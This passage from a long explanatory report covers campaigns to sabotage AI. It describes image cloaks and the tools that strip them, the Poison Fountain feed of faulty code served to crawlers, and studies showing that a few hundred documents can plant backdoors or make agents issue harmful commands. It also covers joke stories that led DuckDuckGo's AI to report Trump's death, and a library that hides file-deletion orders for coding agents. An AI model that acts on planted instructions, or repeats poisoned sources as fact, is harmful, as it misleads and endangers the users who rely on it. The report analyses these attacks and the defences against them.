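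In its reply, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for the warning and confirmed part of their result. In the team's own tests, the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that removing the cloak also removes details of the artist's style, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast work. It later added that the researchers' own code produced better pictures than the copy it had first tested. The team released version 2.1 in the same announcement, and Hönig and colleagues acknowledge that this version protects against the specific attacks in their paper. The Glaze home page now lists version 2.2.

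The two sides also disagree about whether an imperfect cloak is better than none. Zhao's team compares Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak cloak will publish work they would otherwise have held back. Which side is right depends on what the artist would have done without the tool. Someone who has to post a portfolio to get commissions loses little by cloaking it besides some image quality and time. False confidence could be more harmful to someone who would have kept new work private. The Glaze website does tell users that the tool is "not a permanent solution", a limitation the original paper had already acknowledged.

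*LightShed*, a 2025 paper by researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio, describes a system that learns to recognise cloaks from examples made with the cloaking tools. It flagged 99.98 percent of Nightshade images and no clean ones. The filters that Shan and colleagues had tried caught fewer than half of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean ones. The new system also worked against Glaze. According to the University of Cambridge, its developers hope that publishing it will alert artists to the tools' weaknesses.

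Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would still serve its purpose if developers learned to detect the altered pictures and discarded them, because the artists wanted their work kept out of the training data. But LightShed can also remove the cloak, so a developer could clean a picture and train on it anyway. The Glaze website's list of known attacks does not include LightShed. It does include the attack by Hönig and colleagues and an earlier system called IMPRESS, whose methods the Glaze team disputes.

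### Why the artist is at a disadvantage

An artist has to choose a cloak before publishing a picture, but a forger can save a copy and try any number of tools on it, including ones released later. A new version of Glaze protects only what the artist posts from then on, because replacing the old files doesn't remove copies that other people or web archives have kept. As Hönig and colleagues note, a forger needs only one training method that works, so the cloak would have to withstand all of them, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

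Zhao's team keeps Glaze's code private to make attacks harder, but this offers limited protection because anyone can run the program on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze without seeing its code.

Nightshade is in a slightly better position because it only has to get through the filters once, before a developer trains a model, rather than protect a picture forever. Its effect can then persist. In one test, a poisoned model still failed 84 percent of the time on the attacked concept after training on another 200,000 clean images. But a company that tests its models before release would probably notice one that drew cats instead of dogs, and could return to an earlier version. Its customers would then never see the damage, though the company would lose the cost of the training run, which may be enough of a deterrent for Nightshade's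 makers.

### Effects outside the laboratory

The evidence that Nightshade works comes from models that its makers poisoned themselves, and it doesn't establish that artists' uploads have degraded any commercial image generator. Showing that would require finding altered pictures in a company's training data and linking them to particular errors, but companies rarely let outsiders see the data. Zhang and colleagues found that image cloaking was a prominent tactic in anti-AI communities on Reddit, but they traced only text and code into training datasets.

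Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on a commercial service by uploading cloaked works to Scenario, a company that fine-tunes image models for its customers. They did not know what model or method Scenario used. Artists rated the protection successful in more than 92 percent of cases. The cloaks spoiled only the imitations that the researchers had ordered and did not affect Scenario's other customers. The test predates both the attacks by Hönig and colleagues and the LightShed attack.

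Researchers have proposed similar cloaks for music and video. Hönig and colleagues expect these to have the same weakness, since a musician also has to release a track before knowing how someone will train on it. Zhao has taken a different approach to music. In April 2026 his new non-profit, ETCH, released Quicksilver, a program that detects AI-generated songs and does not alter the music (Lovelace, 2026, *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*).

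Image cloaks barely affect agents that work with text. A cloaked painting doesn't change how the language model behind a coding or research agent reads a web page or writes a program. Software that processes the picture itself may also be unaffected. In both teams' experiments, captioning models, which describe images in words, usually still described altered pictures correctly, because the cloaks target the features that image generators use. Those captioning models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones could behave differently. A cloak is most likely to affect an agent indirectly, through a poisoned image generator that may return a cat when the agent requests a picture of a dog.

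## Poison Fountain and its wrong text and code for AI crawlers

Much of a language model's programming ability comes from code and documentation published online. Since around the start of 2026, a project called Poison Fountain has been offering AI crawlers faulty versions of both. Its output resembles real writing far more than the random text in the mazes does. It could also affect the models behind chatbots and coding agents, on which image cloaks have little effect.

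### Who runs it and why

Poison Fountain's members have not given their names. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and The Register reported on it on 11 January 2026, citing an anonymous source inside the project. According to Futurism's summary of that report, the source said the members work for major US AI companies. If so, they are trying to damage the products of their employers or close competitors. The claim rests on this one person's word, and Futurism does not name the companies.

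Poison Fountain's members object to AI itself, whereas artists who cloak their pictures and site owners who build mazes mostly object to how AI companies take their material. In their statement of purpose, the members agree with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now warns against the technology, that machine intelligence is "a threat to the human species". They don't think regulation alone can remove the threat, because AI is already available all over the world, and the source told The Register that "what's left is weapons".

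In a Hacker News thread of the same day, *Poison Fountain* by atomic128, one reader interpreted the project as a kind of copy protection, in which companies that pay for data get an unpoisoned version. That would resemble the argument for Nightshade. Another reader replied that the project's website doesn't read that way at all. The statement of purpose supports this reply because it gives no terms on which the poisoning would stop.

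Readers also argued about what poisoning could achieve if no company gives up. One supporter thought that any period in which AI works badly gives opponents of AI more time to prepare stronger measures. An opponent of poisoning expected the companies to carry on with less stable and less safe models. TechRadar similarly criticizes poisoning for amplifying the errors that critics of AI already complain about. Some supporters want that effect, and one wrote in the thread that "loss in trust of LLM output cannot come soon enough".

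### One feed for many websites

Poison Fountain supplies site owners with wrong text and code to serve to AI crawlers, so they don't have to write any themselves. The project runs a server, known as the feed, that produces a new piece of text or code for every request. Owners set up their sites to recognise requests that seem to come from AI crawlers and pass them on to the feed. The site then returns the feed's response to the crawler as if it were one of the site's own pages. Owners can also hide links to the poisoned material in their pages. On its website, the project calls on readers to join "the war effort" by storing copies of the material and passing them on.

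This arrangement makes the poison hard to block by address. An AI company can easily refuse to collect anything from the feed itself, but pages that other sites relay carry those sites' addresses. The developer can also update the generator for every participating site at once, without any work by the owners. The weakness is that all the sites lose their supply if the feed goes offline.

Site owners who relay the feed also have to trust strangers, because their sites publish whatever the feed's operator sends. A maze like Iocaine instead generates its pages on the owner's own machine. A commenter in atomic128's thread warned that owners could end up hosting material that somebody else would rather not host.

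In February 2026 the developer created a Reddit forum to announce the service. By June the developer had posted setup instructions for common web servers there and announced 11 new versions of the generator. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote 53.6 percent of the 291 posts with a known author and 22.9 percent of the 3,182 comments. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5 percent of the threads, and doubts in 16.3 percent. The researchers conclude that a few developers maintain a shared service while most other participants promote, discuss or question it.

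The subreddit's size is therefore a poor measure of how many websites take part. The researchers coded a wider set of Reddit threads, 45 of which discussed Poison Fountain. In about 12 of those, someone claimed to have deployed it. Other website owners may have joined without posting about it.

### Errors in ordinary-looking documents

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026. About half were code and half text, and 98 percent were unique. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 were written as technical documentation and seven as news.

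The project's aims partly explain this. Its source described the poison to The Register as code with logic errors and other bugs, and models learn to write code from documentation too. The way the generator works probably matters as well. The material that recurs across responses is genuine, such as function names, licence notices and standard passages from software development kits. This suggests that the generator plants errors in real code and manuals, which would leave their appearance intact.

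A commenter in atomic128's thread posted a sample and challenged others to find the mistakes at a glance. The short program is meant to calculate how large the Earth appears from a satellite, but it gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts the satellite's altitude instead of adding it. Another program, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, saves an empty value when there is data to save and tries to save the data when there is none. One text refers to Python 3.20, a version that doesn't exist.

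To find out how common such errors are, three of the researchers checked 322 documents by hand. They looked for false facts, broken logic and mistakes with APIs, the sets of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs. The API mistakes were calls to functions that don't exist and misuse of functions that do. They found at least one defect in 66.5 percent of the code documents and 69.6 percent of the texts. More than half of the code documents misused a real API, and 41.8 percent of the texts stated something false.

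The three checkers agreed closely, so these figures describe the feed fairly reliably. The checkers found no errors in about a third of the output, and training on that third would presumably not harm a model. Ordinary code also has bugs, but the researchers did not audit any in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse the feed's code is than the code models already learn from.

### How far the output gets towards a training set

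Common Crawl captured the feed 14 times between January and June 2026. Each capture holds a different document, ten of them code and four text. All 14 came from the project's own address. The researchers also looked up a website that somebody else had connected to the feed, and the archive had no record of it.

The archive could contain more poisoned pages under other sites' addresses, but searching for a telltale phrase would not find them, because each error the checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses and everything that recurred was genuine.

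Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a rebuilt version of the pipeline that prepared training data for StarCoder2, an open coding model. The pipeline kept 93.6 percent of the Poison Fountain documents, compared with 95.0 percent of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. It removes near-duplicates, machine-generated files and files with odd formatting, but it doesn't run programs or check what they do. Filtering therefore barely changed the proportion of faulty code, which fell from 66.5 percent to 65.2 percent.

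This result depends on the code reaching public repositories, the project folders that programmers share on sites such as GitHub. StarCoder2's developers took their files from repositories, but Poison Fountain sends its output to web crawlers, so somebody would have to upload it to a repository. A separate program called Slopinator does this automatically, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how much poisoned code it has put online.

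**Text.** The result for text depends heavily on the pipeline, as the table shows.

| Material | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM-baseline pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text seems to survive two of the three pipelines more often than ordinary web pages do, mostly because it is in English and most of the web pages were not. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language filter, 33.2 percent survived FineWeb and 46.8 percent survived C4. Compared with those pages, the poison survived much less often in one pipeline and slightly more often in the other.

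None of the pipelines removed Poison Fountain's text for being wrong. A single rule about the form of the words caused nearly all the removals, and it removed genuine documentation even more often. A developer who relaxed the rule to keep more documentation would also let in more of the poisoned text.

Poison Fountain text scored better than real web text on two measures of quality, although some programmers expected filters to catch it easily. One commenter on Hacker News predicted that statistical tests like those search engines use against spam would remove it without anyone noticing. Such tests often measure perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model, because nonsense is hard to predict. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for real web text. DCLM-baseline's quality classifier rated 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain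 text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 percent of ordinary English pages.

The same commenter suggested asking a language model whether each document makes sense. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by giving six models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.57 against the human verdicts, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. Three models flagged close to the true share of documents as faulty, but they flagged the wrong ones. The six did not include the strongest models of 2026, which might do much better.

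AI companies may also have methods that the public pipelines lack. Another commenter described, without giving evidence, large data-quality departments that test whether new data improves a model. Such a test would judge data by its effect instead of its form. Companies can also collect samples from the feed, as Zhang and colleagues did, and train a filter to recognise them. LightShed's developers used this approach against cloaked pictures. Poison Fountain's developer often releases new versions, which could make such a filter go out of date, so the company would have to keep collecting samples.

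Because Zhang and colleagues trained no model on the feed's output, their results leave open whether it makes any model worse.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Poison Fountain cites an experiment that suggests poisoning takes little effort. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team tested whether the models would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

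The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already indicates visibly broken text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest models in the experiment, which were trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many.

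The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same, though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training a partly trained model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned finished chatbots to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

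### Why a backdoor is different from a worse model

The models in this experiment did not become less accurate in general, and the team did not intend them to. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only while it stays hidden, so the model has to work normally without the trigger. Anthropic's researchers carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and graphs in Anthropic's account show that output without the trigger remained fluent throughout. This is discouraging for someone who wants to ruin a model, because even 500 documents full of gibberish did no visible damage to ordinary output.

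The word-counting method that the mazes use to write their text gives a simple picture of the difference. Suppose a program estimates how often a wrong continuation should follow some context *c*, such as a phrase or the name of a function:

share wrong after *c* = wrong examples of *c* ÷ (wrong examples of *c* + right examples of *c*)

A rare trigger appears in no clean documents, so 250 poisoned documents make up 100 percent of its examples, however large the rest of the dataset is. A popular function might appear correctly in 100,000 documents. Adding 250 wrong examples would make about 0.25 percent of its examples wrong, and that share shrinks as the dataset grows. These figures are only a rough illustration, because language models do much more than count.

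Like the maze pages, Poison Fountain's documents share no trigger. They contain different errors about different subjects, and almost no error occurs twice. Within hours, a commenter in atomic128's thread asked how poison that keeps changing could achieve "a specific measurable objective". The project's members don't need a specific result, since any loss of accuracy would suit them. But that means they can't rely on the figure of 250, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents they would need instead.

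Anthropic says it is unclear whether the backdoor result holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about frontier models and notes that the experiment showed only gibberish and not, for example, data theft.

Anthropic thinks poisoning also somewhat favours the defender because the attacker, like an artist who cloaks a picture, has to publish first. It also thinks attackers have more trouble getting any document into a training set than producing enough documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

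### Backdoors that survive later training

Souly and colleagues did not establish whether such backdoors survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or agent. In the test with German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process from poisoned pretraining to a working agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

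The researchers trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1 percent was poison. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a harmful computer command. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The trigger was either a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, or a type of ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request.

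The backdoor survived post-training. With the ordinary-text trigger and the more effective of two styles of poison, the largest model issued the harmful command for 92.7 percent of the test prompts, against 13.1 percent for the smallest. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5 and 2.1 percent. These rates count a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. Straight after the initial training the rates were low, because the models had not yet learned the format of agent requests. The first stage of post-training taught them that format and brought the highest rate to 92.0 percent, and the later stages barely changed it.

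Most of these results required far more poison than the 250 documents, since 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about 240 times as much. However, the largest model still issued the command on some prompts when the share fell to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in the earlier experiment. Hu and colleagues therefore showed that a backdoor can cause a harmful action as well as gibberish, although their largest model is smaller than the largest in the 2025 study and far smaller than commercial models.

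Their work offers little support for Poison Fountain. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command. Despite training on one hundred million tokens of deliberately false documents, they also did as well as clean models on general tests after the initial training, with averages of 58.5 and 58.3 percent at the largest size. The comparison with Poison Fountain is imperfect because all those documents taught the same false rule, whereas Poison Fountain spreads its errors widely. Still, these results suggest that a developer could train on a lot of bad text without users noticing.

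### When a coding agent reads the page

The feed's output can also reach a model outside training. Coding agents often look up documentation while they work, and some fetch pages with software that a website could easily mistake for a crawler. A site that has joined Poison Fountain might then send the agent a faulty document instead of the page it requested. One Hacker News commenter expected the project to affect AI web search more than training, because companies clean their training data. An agent that works through its user's browser is more likely to be mistaken for a person and get the real page.

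Zhang and colleagues' trial of six models as checkers gives some idea of the risk to agents, which they did not test. The models were given the faulty documents and told to look for errors. Human checkers found misuse of a real API in 40.4 percent of all documents, while no model reported it in more than 28.6 percent. An agent that opens a page to learn how a function works has less reason to suspect errors than those models did.

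Unlike those models, an agent can run the code. The satellite program would fail as soon as the agent ran it for a satellite in low orbit. Because of the wrong subtraction, the program tries to calculate the arcsine of a number greater than 1, which has no real value, and Python stops with an error. But the program that saves an empty value in place of data may run without an error, and the agent's user might discover the loss much later. Only a test that compares the result with the correct answer would catch this mistake.

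A wrong document is most likely to mislead an agent when the code runs, the result looks plausible and nobody has written a test for it. The error then harms the person using the agent, and the company that trained the model may never hear about it.

### What developers can check

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check whether the APIs in a document exist, whether its programs behave properly and whether its factual claims are true. They also suggest using protesters' announcements to identify suspicious sources.

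Looking up whether a function exists is the easiest of these checks, but it would catch little beyond the occasional invented name. Among Python documents that used the standard library, 3.4 percent of Poison Fountain's referred to something that isn't in it, compared with 3.8 percent of real ones. Real code also failed more often than Poison Fountain's when the researchers checked whether the outside libraries it loads could be found. Lists of valid names are also never complete. One that the researchers built from half of a large collection of genuine code flagged 61.5 percent of the genuine names in the other half as fake.

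Running the code reveals more but takes more computation, and many documents contain fragments that won't run alone. AI companies already run enormous amounts of code in reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. Several commenters in atomic128's thread argued that much of the recent progress in AI comes from this stage, which poisoned web pages don't affect. A model that had learned to misuse a function would fail any task that depended on that function, and could then learn to use it correctly. Reinforcement learning would be less likely to correct mistakes with rarely used functions, which may never come up in the tasks.

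Checking a document's provenance, or where it came from, works even when the text looks perfect. Zhang and colleagues found Poison Fountain's captured output at addresses that community members had posted, and a developer can read the same posts and exclude those sites. Sites whose owners join without announcing it are harder to find. A developer could request the same page once as a declared crawler and once through an ordinary browser, then compare the results. Doing this for billions of pages would be expensive, but checking a few pages from each site might be enough to expose one that relays the feed.

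Coding agents have an easier way to check how a function works before relying on a web page that describes it. They can read the library's code, which is often already on the user's computer.

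## The Reddit group that writes false stories for AI search tools

Poison Fountain disguises its errors, but the members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group founded in January 2026, write stories that no attentive person would believe. They hope AI models will repeat these stories, and in June DuckDuckGo's AI search feature repeated one, reporting that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

### A group that stays in character

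Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* put the group's membership at 45,000 around the time of the incident. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) gave 46,000 in August, so the publicity seems to have attracted few new members. These totals include people who only read the jokes, so they don't show how many members write them. AdNews calls the group r/poison at one point, probably by mistake, since the Reddit spokesperson it quotes and the other reports call it r/poisonai.

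The group describes itself as "the world's #1 source for Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information!" Members post that US regulators have ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally three-bean soup, and that the video game GTA VI has sold out until 2030. Other members reply as if every story were true. The group's favourite story is that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies, and some members complain that AI models are wrong to insist he is alive.

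According to Tom's Guide, the members want to show how readily AI models present false information as fact. This aim is more modest than Poison Fountain's, and one embarrassing answer is enough to achieve it.

### How the joke became an answer

AdNews quotes one of the Reddit posts behind the incident. In it, Trump dies on 7 June 2026 after a bite from Vance, who died two days earlier "aged 205". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has told Trump that the bite will make him immortal. Kennedy's evidence is an article he wrote in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet when he was 14.

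A website called WKNA49 published the story in the style of a local news report. It described the crayon article as "literature Kennedy produced during his youth" and attributed the claim about his advice to "sources familiar with the situation". Tom's Guide took WKNA49 for an official news channel, but the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI* calls it a fake local news site, and the AI Incident Database lists its article as false. None of these accounts establishes who runs the site or whether that person belongs to the Reddit group.

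According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, each answer from its AI search feature, Search Assist, links to one or two sources. In the screenshot that Futurism published, the sources were the WKNA49 article and a genuine ABC News story about an Ohio man who died of rabies. The ABC News story did not mention Trump. The answer gave a date of death and referred to unconventional treatments that Kennedy had recommended, but it left out the crayon and the 205-year-old vice president.

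Tom's Guide calls the error a hallucination, a term that usually means a model has made something up. This answer mostly repeated its main source, so the error came from relying on that source. Dellinger (2026) points out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models. The ones he lists are mostly small, cheap versions, and he doesn't say which one wrote the answer.

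The group's role in the error is also less direct than the headlines suggest. Tom's Guide and the blog post both report that Search Assist drew on Reddit posts, but the screenshot shows no citations to Reddit. The posts may have reached the model without being cited, or only through WKNA49. If they came only through WKNA49, the joke might not have spread beyond Reddit without a website that looked like a news outlet.

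No report says when the false answer first appeared. The story dates from 7 June and the press noticed the answer on 25 June, so it went unreported for at most 18 days. DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and announced further updates.

Reddit took no action against the group. A spokesperson told AdNews that r/poisonai "is clearly satire" and that Reddit would not generally consider its content misleading under current policy. That is a reasonable judgement about people who visit the group, because the name and the surrounding posts make the joke clear, but people who read only the search tool's answer don't see either.

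### Why search is easier to mislead than training

A single maze page can have little effect on a model trained on hundreds of millions of documents, but the rabies answer cited only two sources, and one was the WKNA49 article. Several features of AI search give a single page this much influence.

An unusual question matches few pages. Trump never had rabies, so journalists had no reason to write about it, and the pages that best matched the question were false. Researchers call this lack of reliable pages a data void. The query in Futurism's screenshot was "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he did. A question about what the president did that week would have matched thousands of accurate reports. AdNews says the false answer appeared when users asked whether Trump was dead. That would be a more serious error, because people might sincerely ask that question, but the screenshot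 doesn't show it.

A newly invented story also has an advantage because search engines tend to favour recent pages when a question is about the news.

The model then has to assess which pages are reliable. Harold Triedman, a researcher at Cornell, told 404 Media that many AI research tools treat text as more likely to be accurate if it resembles the question (*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*). His colleague Tingwei Zhang said that models treat a random Reddit comment as almost as credible as a government website.

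Finally, the summary removes the signs that a post is a joke. A visitor to r/poisonai sees the group's name, the replies and other absurd stories, while the search tool's user gets a few sentences in a neutral tone. This problem is older than the group. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. When examples like this spread in May 2024, Google told Fortune (2024) that they were "generally very uncommon queries". That fairly defended the product's average quality, but uncommon queries also have the fewest good pages to draw on.

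### One invented page about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that a single web article can fill a data void. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was following up a tip about manipulating AI tools. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, putting himself first and citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

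The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Germain's account in a post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The title is misleading, because answers that changed within a day must have come from retrieval rather than training. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that, according to Google's data, almost nobody searched for the subject, so Germain had no competition.

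Some of the chatbots noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. Their answers evidently depended on signs of humour in the article and, to some extent, on the page's description of itself.

News coverage of the hoax then changed the answers by supplying the accurate pages that had been missing. On the day Schneier's (2026) post appeared, a reader asked the chatbot Grok about hot-dog-eating journalists. Grok named Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and explained that he had published a fake article to test AI models. Publicity therefore tends to correct the false answers a hoax produces, but they may persist if nobody notices it.

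Other people have had similar results with equally obscure subjects. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists a report in The Register about an invented champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!, whom several chatbots accepted based on a $12 web domain and one Wikipedia edit. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) describes a fictitious cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Google's AI Overviews still presented the cat as real in February.

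### Believable lies and ordinary questions

A false claim can also affect common questions if it is believable. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and combine the results into a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three of these agents whose code is public. Pages that ordinary users can write or edit, on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs the agents retrieved. The same few pages often came up for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

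The researchers altered search results before the agents received them, without posting anything on the live web. In one test, they added a short recommendation for Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, to a Reddit result about food in Austin, Texas. The agent then called the restaurant "highly recommended" in its report and cited the Reddit page. Across the topics, when the search engine returned a result with such an addition, 38 to 51 percent of the reports mentioned the invented name. The rate was 30 to 53 percent when the agents read whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text made up at most 4 percent of the words.

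These rates assume that the false text stays online and that the search engine returns it, so the success rate on the live web would be lower. The team could not test the attack on commercial systems without publishing false material. However, 12.1 percent of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research led to pages where users can add text, so that product has some exposure to this attack.

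A false report that a president has died contradicts almost everything else published about him that week, while nothing else the agent reads contradicts an invented restaurant in Austin. The results for Sol Azteca therefore don't suggest that r/poisonai could change the answers to common questions with its usual material. To do that, its members would have to write duller, more plausible lies, which would spoil the joke and be more likely to deceive people.

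In 2024, Londoners on Reddit who were tired of tourists crowding their favourite restaurants began posting false but plausible praise for Angus Steakhouse, a chain that many locals avoid, hoping that search engines and AI tools would recommend it. They objected to crowds at least as much as to AI, so the case only partly counts as AI sabotage. The harm falls on tourists who get a disappointing steak and may never learn that the recommendation was false.

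### The comparison with brand optimisation

Companies also write for AI search tools to get their products into the answers, a practice the industry calls answer engine optimisation, or AEO. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the poisoning groups do something functionally similar, and that depending on one's perspective, "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

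Ford is right about the technique. In June 2026 404 Media reported that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been secretly flooding r/biohackers, a Reddit group about improving one's body, with posts meant for chatbots to collect. TechSpot quoted the group's moderators as writing, "Companies are using us for AEO". The moderators banned new posts on both subjects, so genuine members lost a place to discuss them. Like the people who wrote the rabies story, the sellers relied on AI tools to repeat what they found on Reddit.

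A seller needs people to keep trusting the AI tool's answer, so the text has to be plausible and hide the seller's interest. The members of r/poisonai, however, announce what they are doing, and their joke works best when everyone can see that the tool was wrong. By then the company is likely to correct the answer.

The group's openness also makes it easier to filter out. A search company can exclude r/poisonai by name, although that would not stop copies on sites like WKNA49. A seller's posts are harder to filter because they are mixed in with honest ones. Zhang told 404 Media that planted text is hard to distinguish from a real user's comment, since people do recommend restaurants to each other. When he and his colleagues removed all user-written pages from the search results, the attack stopped working but the agents' reports got worse. Simple automatic detectors did not reliably find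 the planted text.

Reddit treats the two differently as well. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes the company's campaign against marketing posts. Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much covert marketing gets through.

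Covert marketing is probably more harmful than the group's false stories. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated an attack on 460 high-risk questions about medical supplements, and altering a single page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10 percent of the time. Someone might swallow a product because of such an answer, while a reader told that a latte is a soup is unlikely to do anything as dangerous.

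### The same route with a state's resources

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian news sites, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the network aims to dominate search results and get its claims into AI models rather than reach human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time and often cited Pravda articles.

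Russian propaganda exploits data voids too. After an attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish fighter pilot called Jepp Hansen. No such pilot exists, so anyone who searched for the name early on would have found little except the false report. The rabies story used the same technique, but the pilot story is believable and its creators don't want anyone to find out it is false.

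DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that an AI company can stop its search tool from using a propaganda site by blocking the domain. This is easy with one fake local news site but harder with 150, especially when others can appear. Common Crawl had also archived about 40,000 of the Pravda network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Some of that material could end up in training data, where blocking the domain no longer helps.

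### Readers who had not taken a side

None of the reports estimates how many people received the rabies answer from DuckDuckGo. The number may be small because the query in the screenshot was so specific. Most people who heard about the answer probably learned of it from news stories that explained the mistake. False rumours of Trump's death had spread much further without any group trying to fool AI. PBS reported that one August 2025 post on X announcing his death received 13.8 million views.

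The answer could still mislead someone who had never heard of r/poisonai, because it looked like any other result and cited what appeared to be a local broadcaster. This reader had only used a search engine that happened to write summaries, and had done nothing to provoke the group.

The political joke was easy to check, but a false answer about health can do damage before anyone corrects it. The original Reddit post included the claim that a rabid bite was "perfectly safe". If someone who had just been bitten asked what to do, their question would match a large body of sound medical advice, so the post would be unlikely to affect the answer. But good sources don't guarantee a good answer, even without sabotage. According to Fortune, the errors that users reported in 2024 included a Google AI answer that recommended exactly the wrong response to a rattlesnake bite.

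DuckDuckGo was also an odd company to embarrass. It lets users turn off its AI features, and earlier that month it had released a browser extension that promoted its "No AI" search. Dellinger blames the company for keeping an AI feature while it profited from the backlash against AI. But the rabies story did no harm to Google, whose AI summaries many of DuckDuckGo's new users were trying to escape.

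Wilkowski argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes, and that companies can repair isolated failures. The rabies story falls far short of that. It may have done more to reduce trust in AI search. Ford expects that trust to decline, but he also expects the effects of poisoning to be increasingly hard to measure among all the other false material online.

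## Open-source projects that leave messages for coding agents

A coding agent can act on what it reads, while an AI search tool that fetches a false story can only repeat it. Much of what coding agents read comes from software written by strangers. In May 2026 Johannes Link, the only developer of the Java testing library jqwik, began using the library's output to tell agents to delete files. By September two large Linux projects had added their own commands to the instruction files that agents read before starting work. These commands are meant to expose people who submit AI-written code without reading it, and they do not delete anything.

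### The hidden line in jqwik 1.10.0

Programmers use jqwik for property-based testing. They state a rule that should hold for every input, for instance that reversing a list twice gives back the original, and the library generates many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule.

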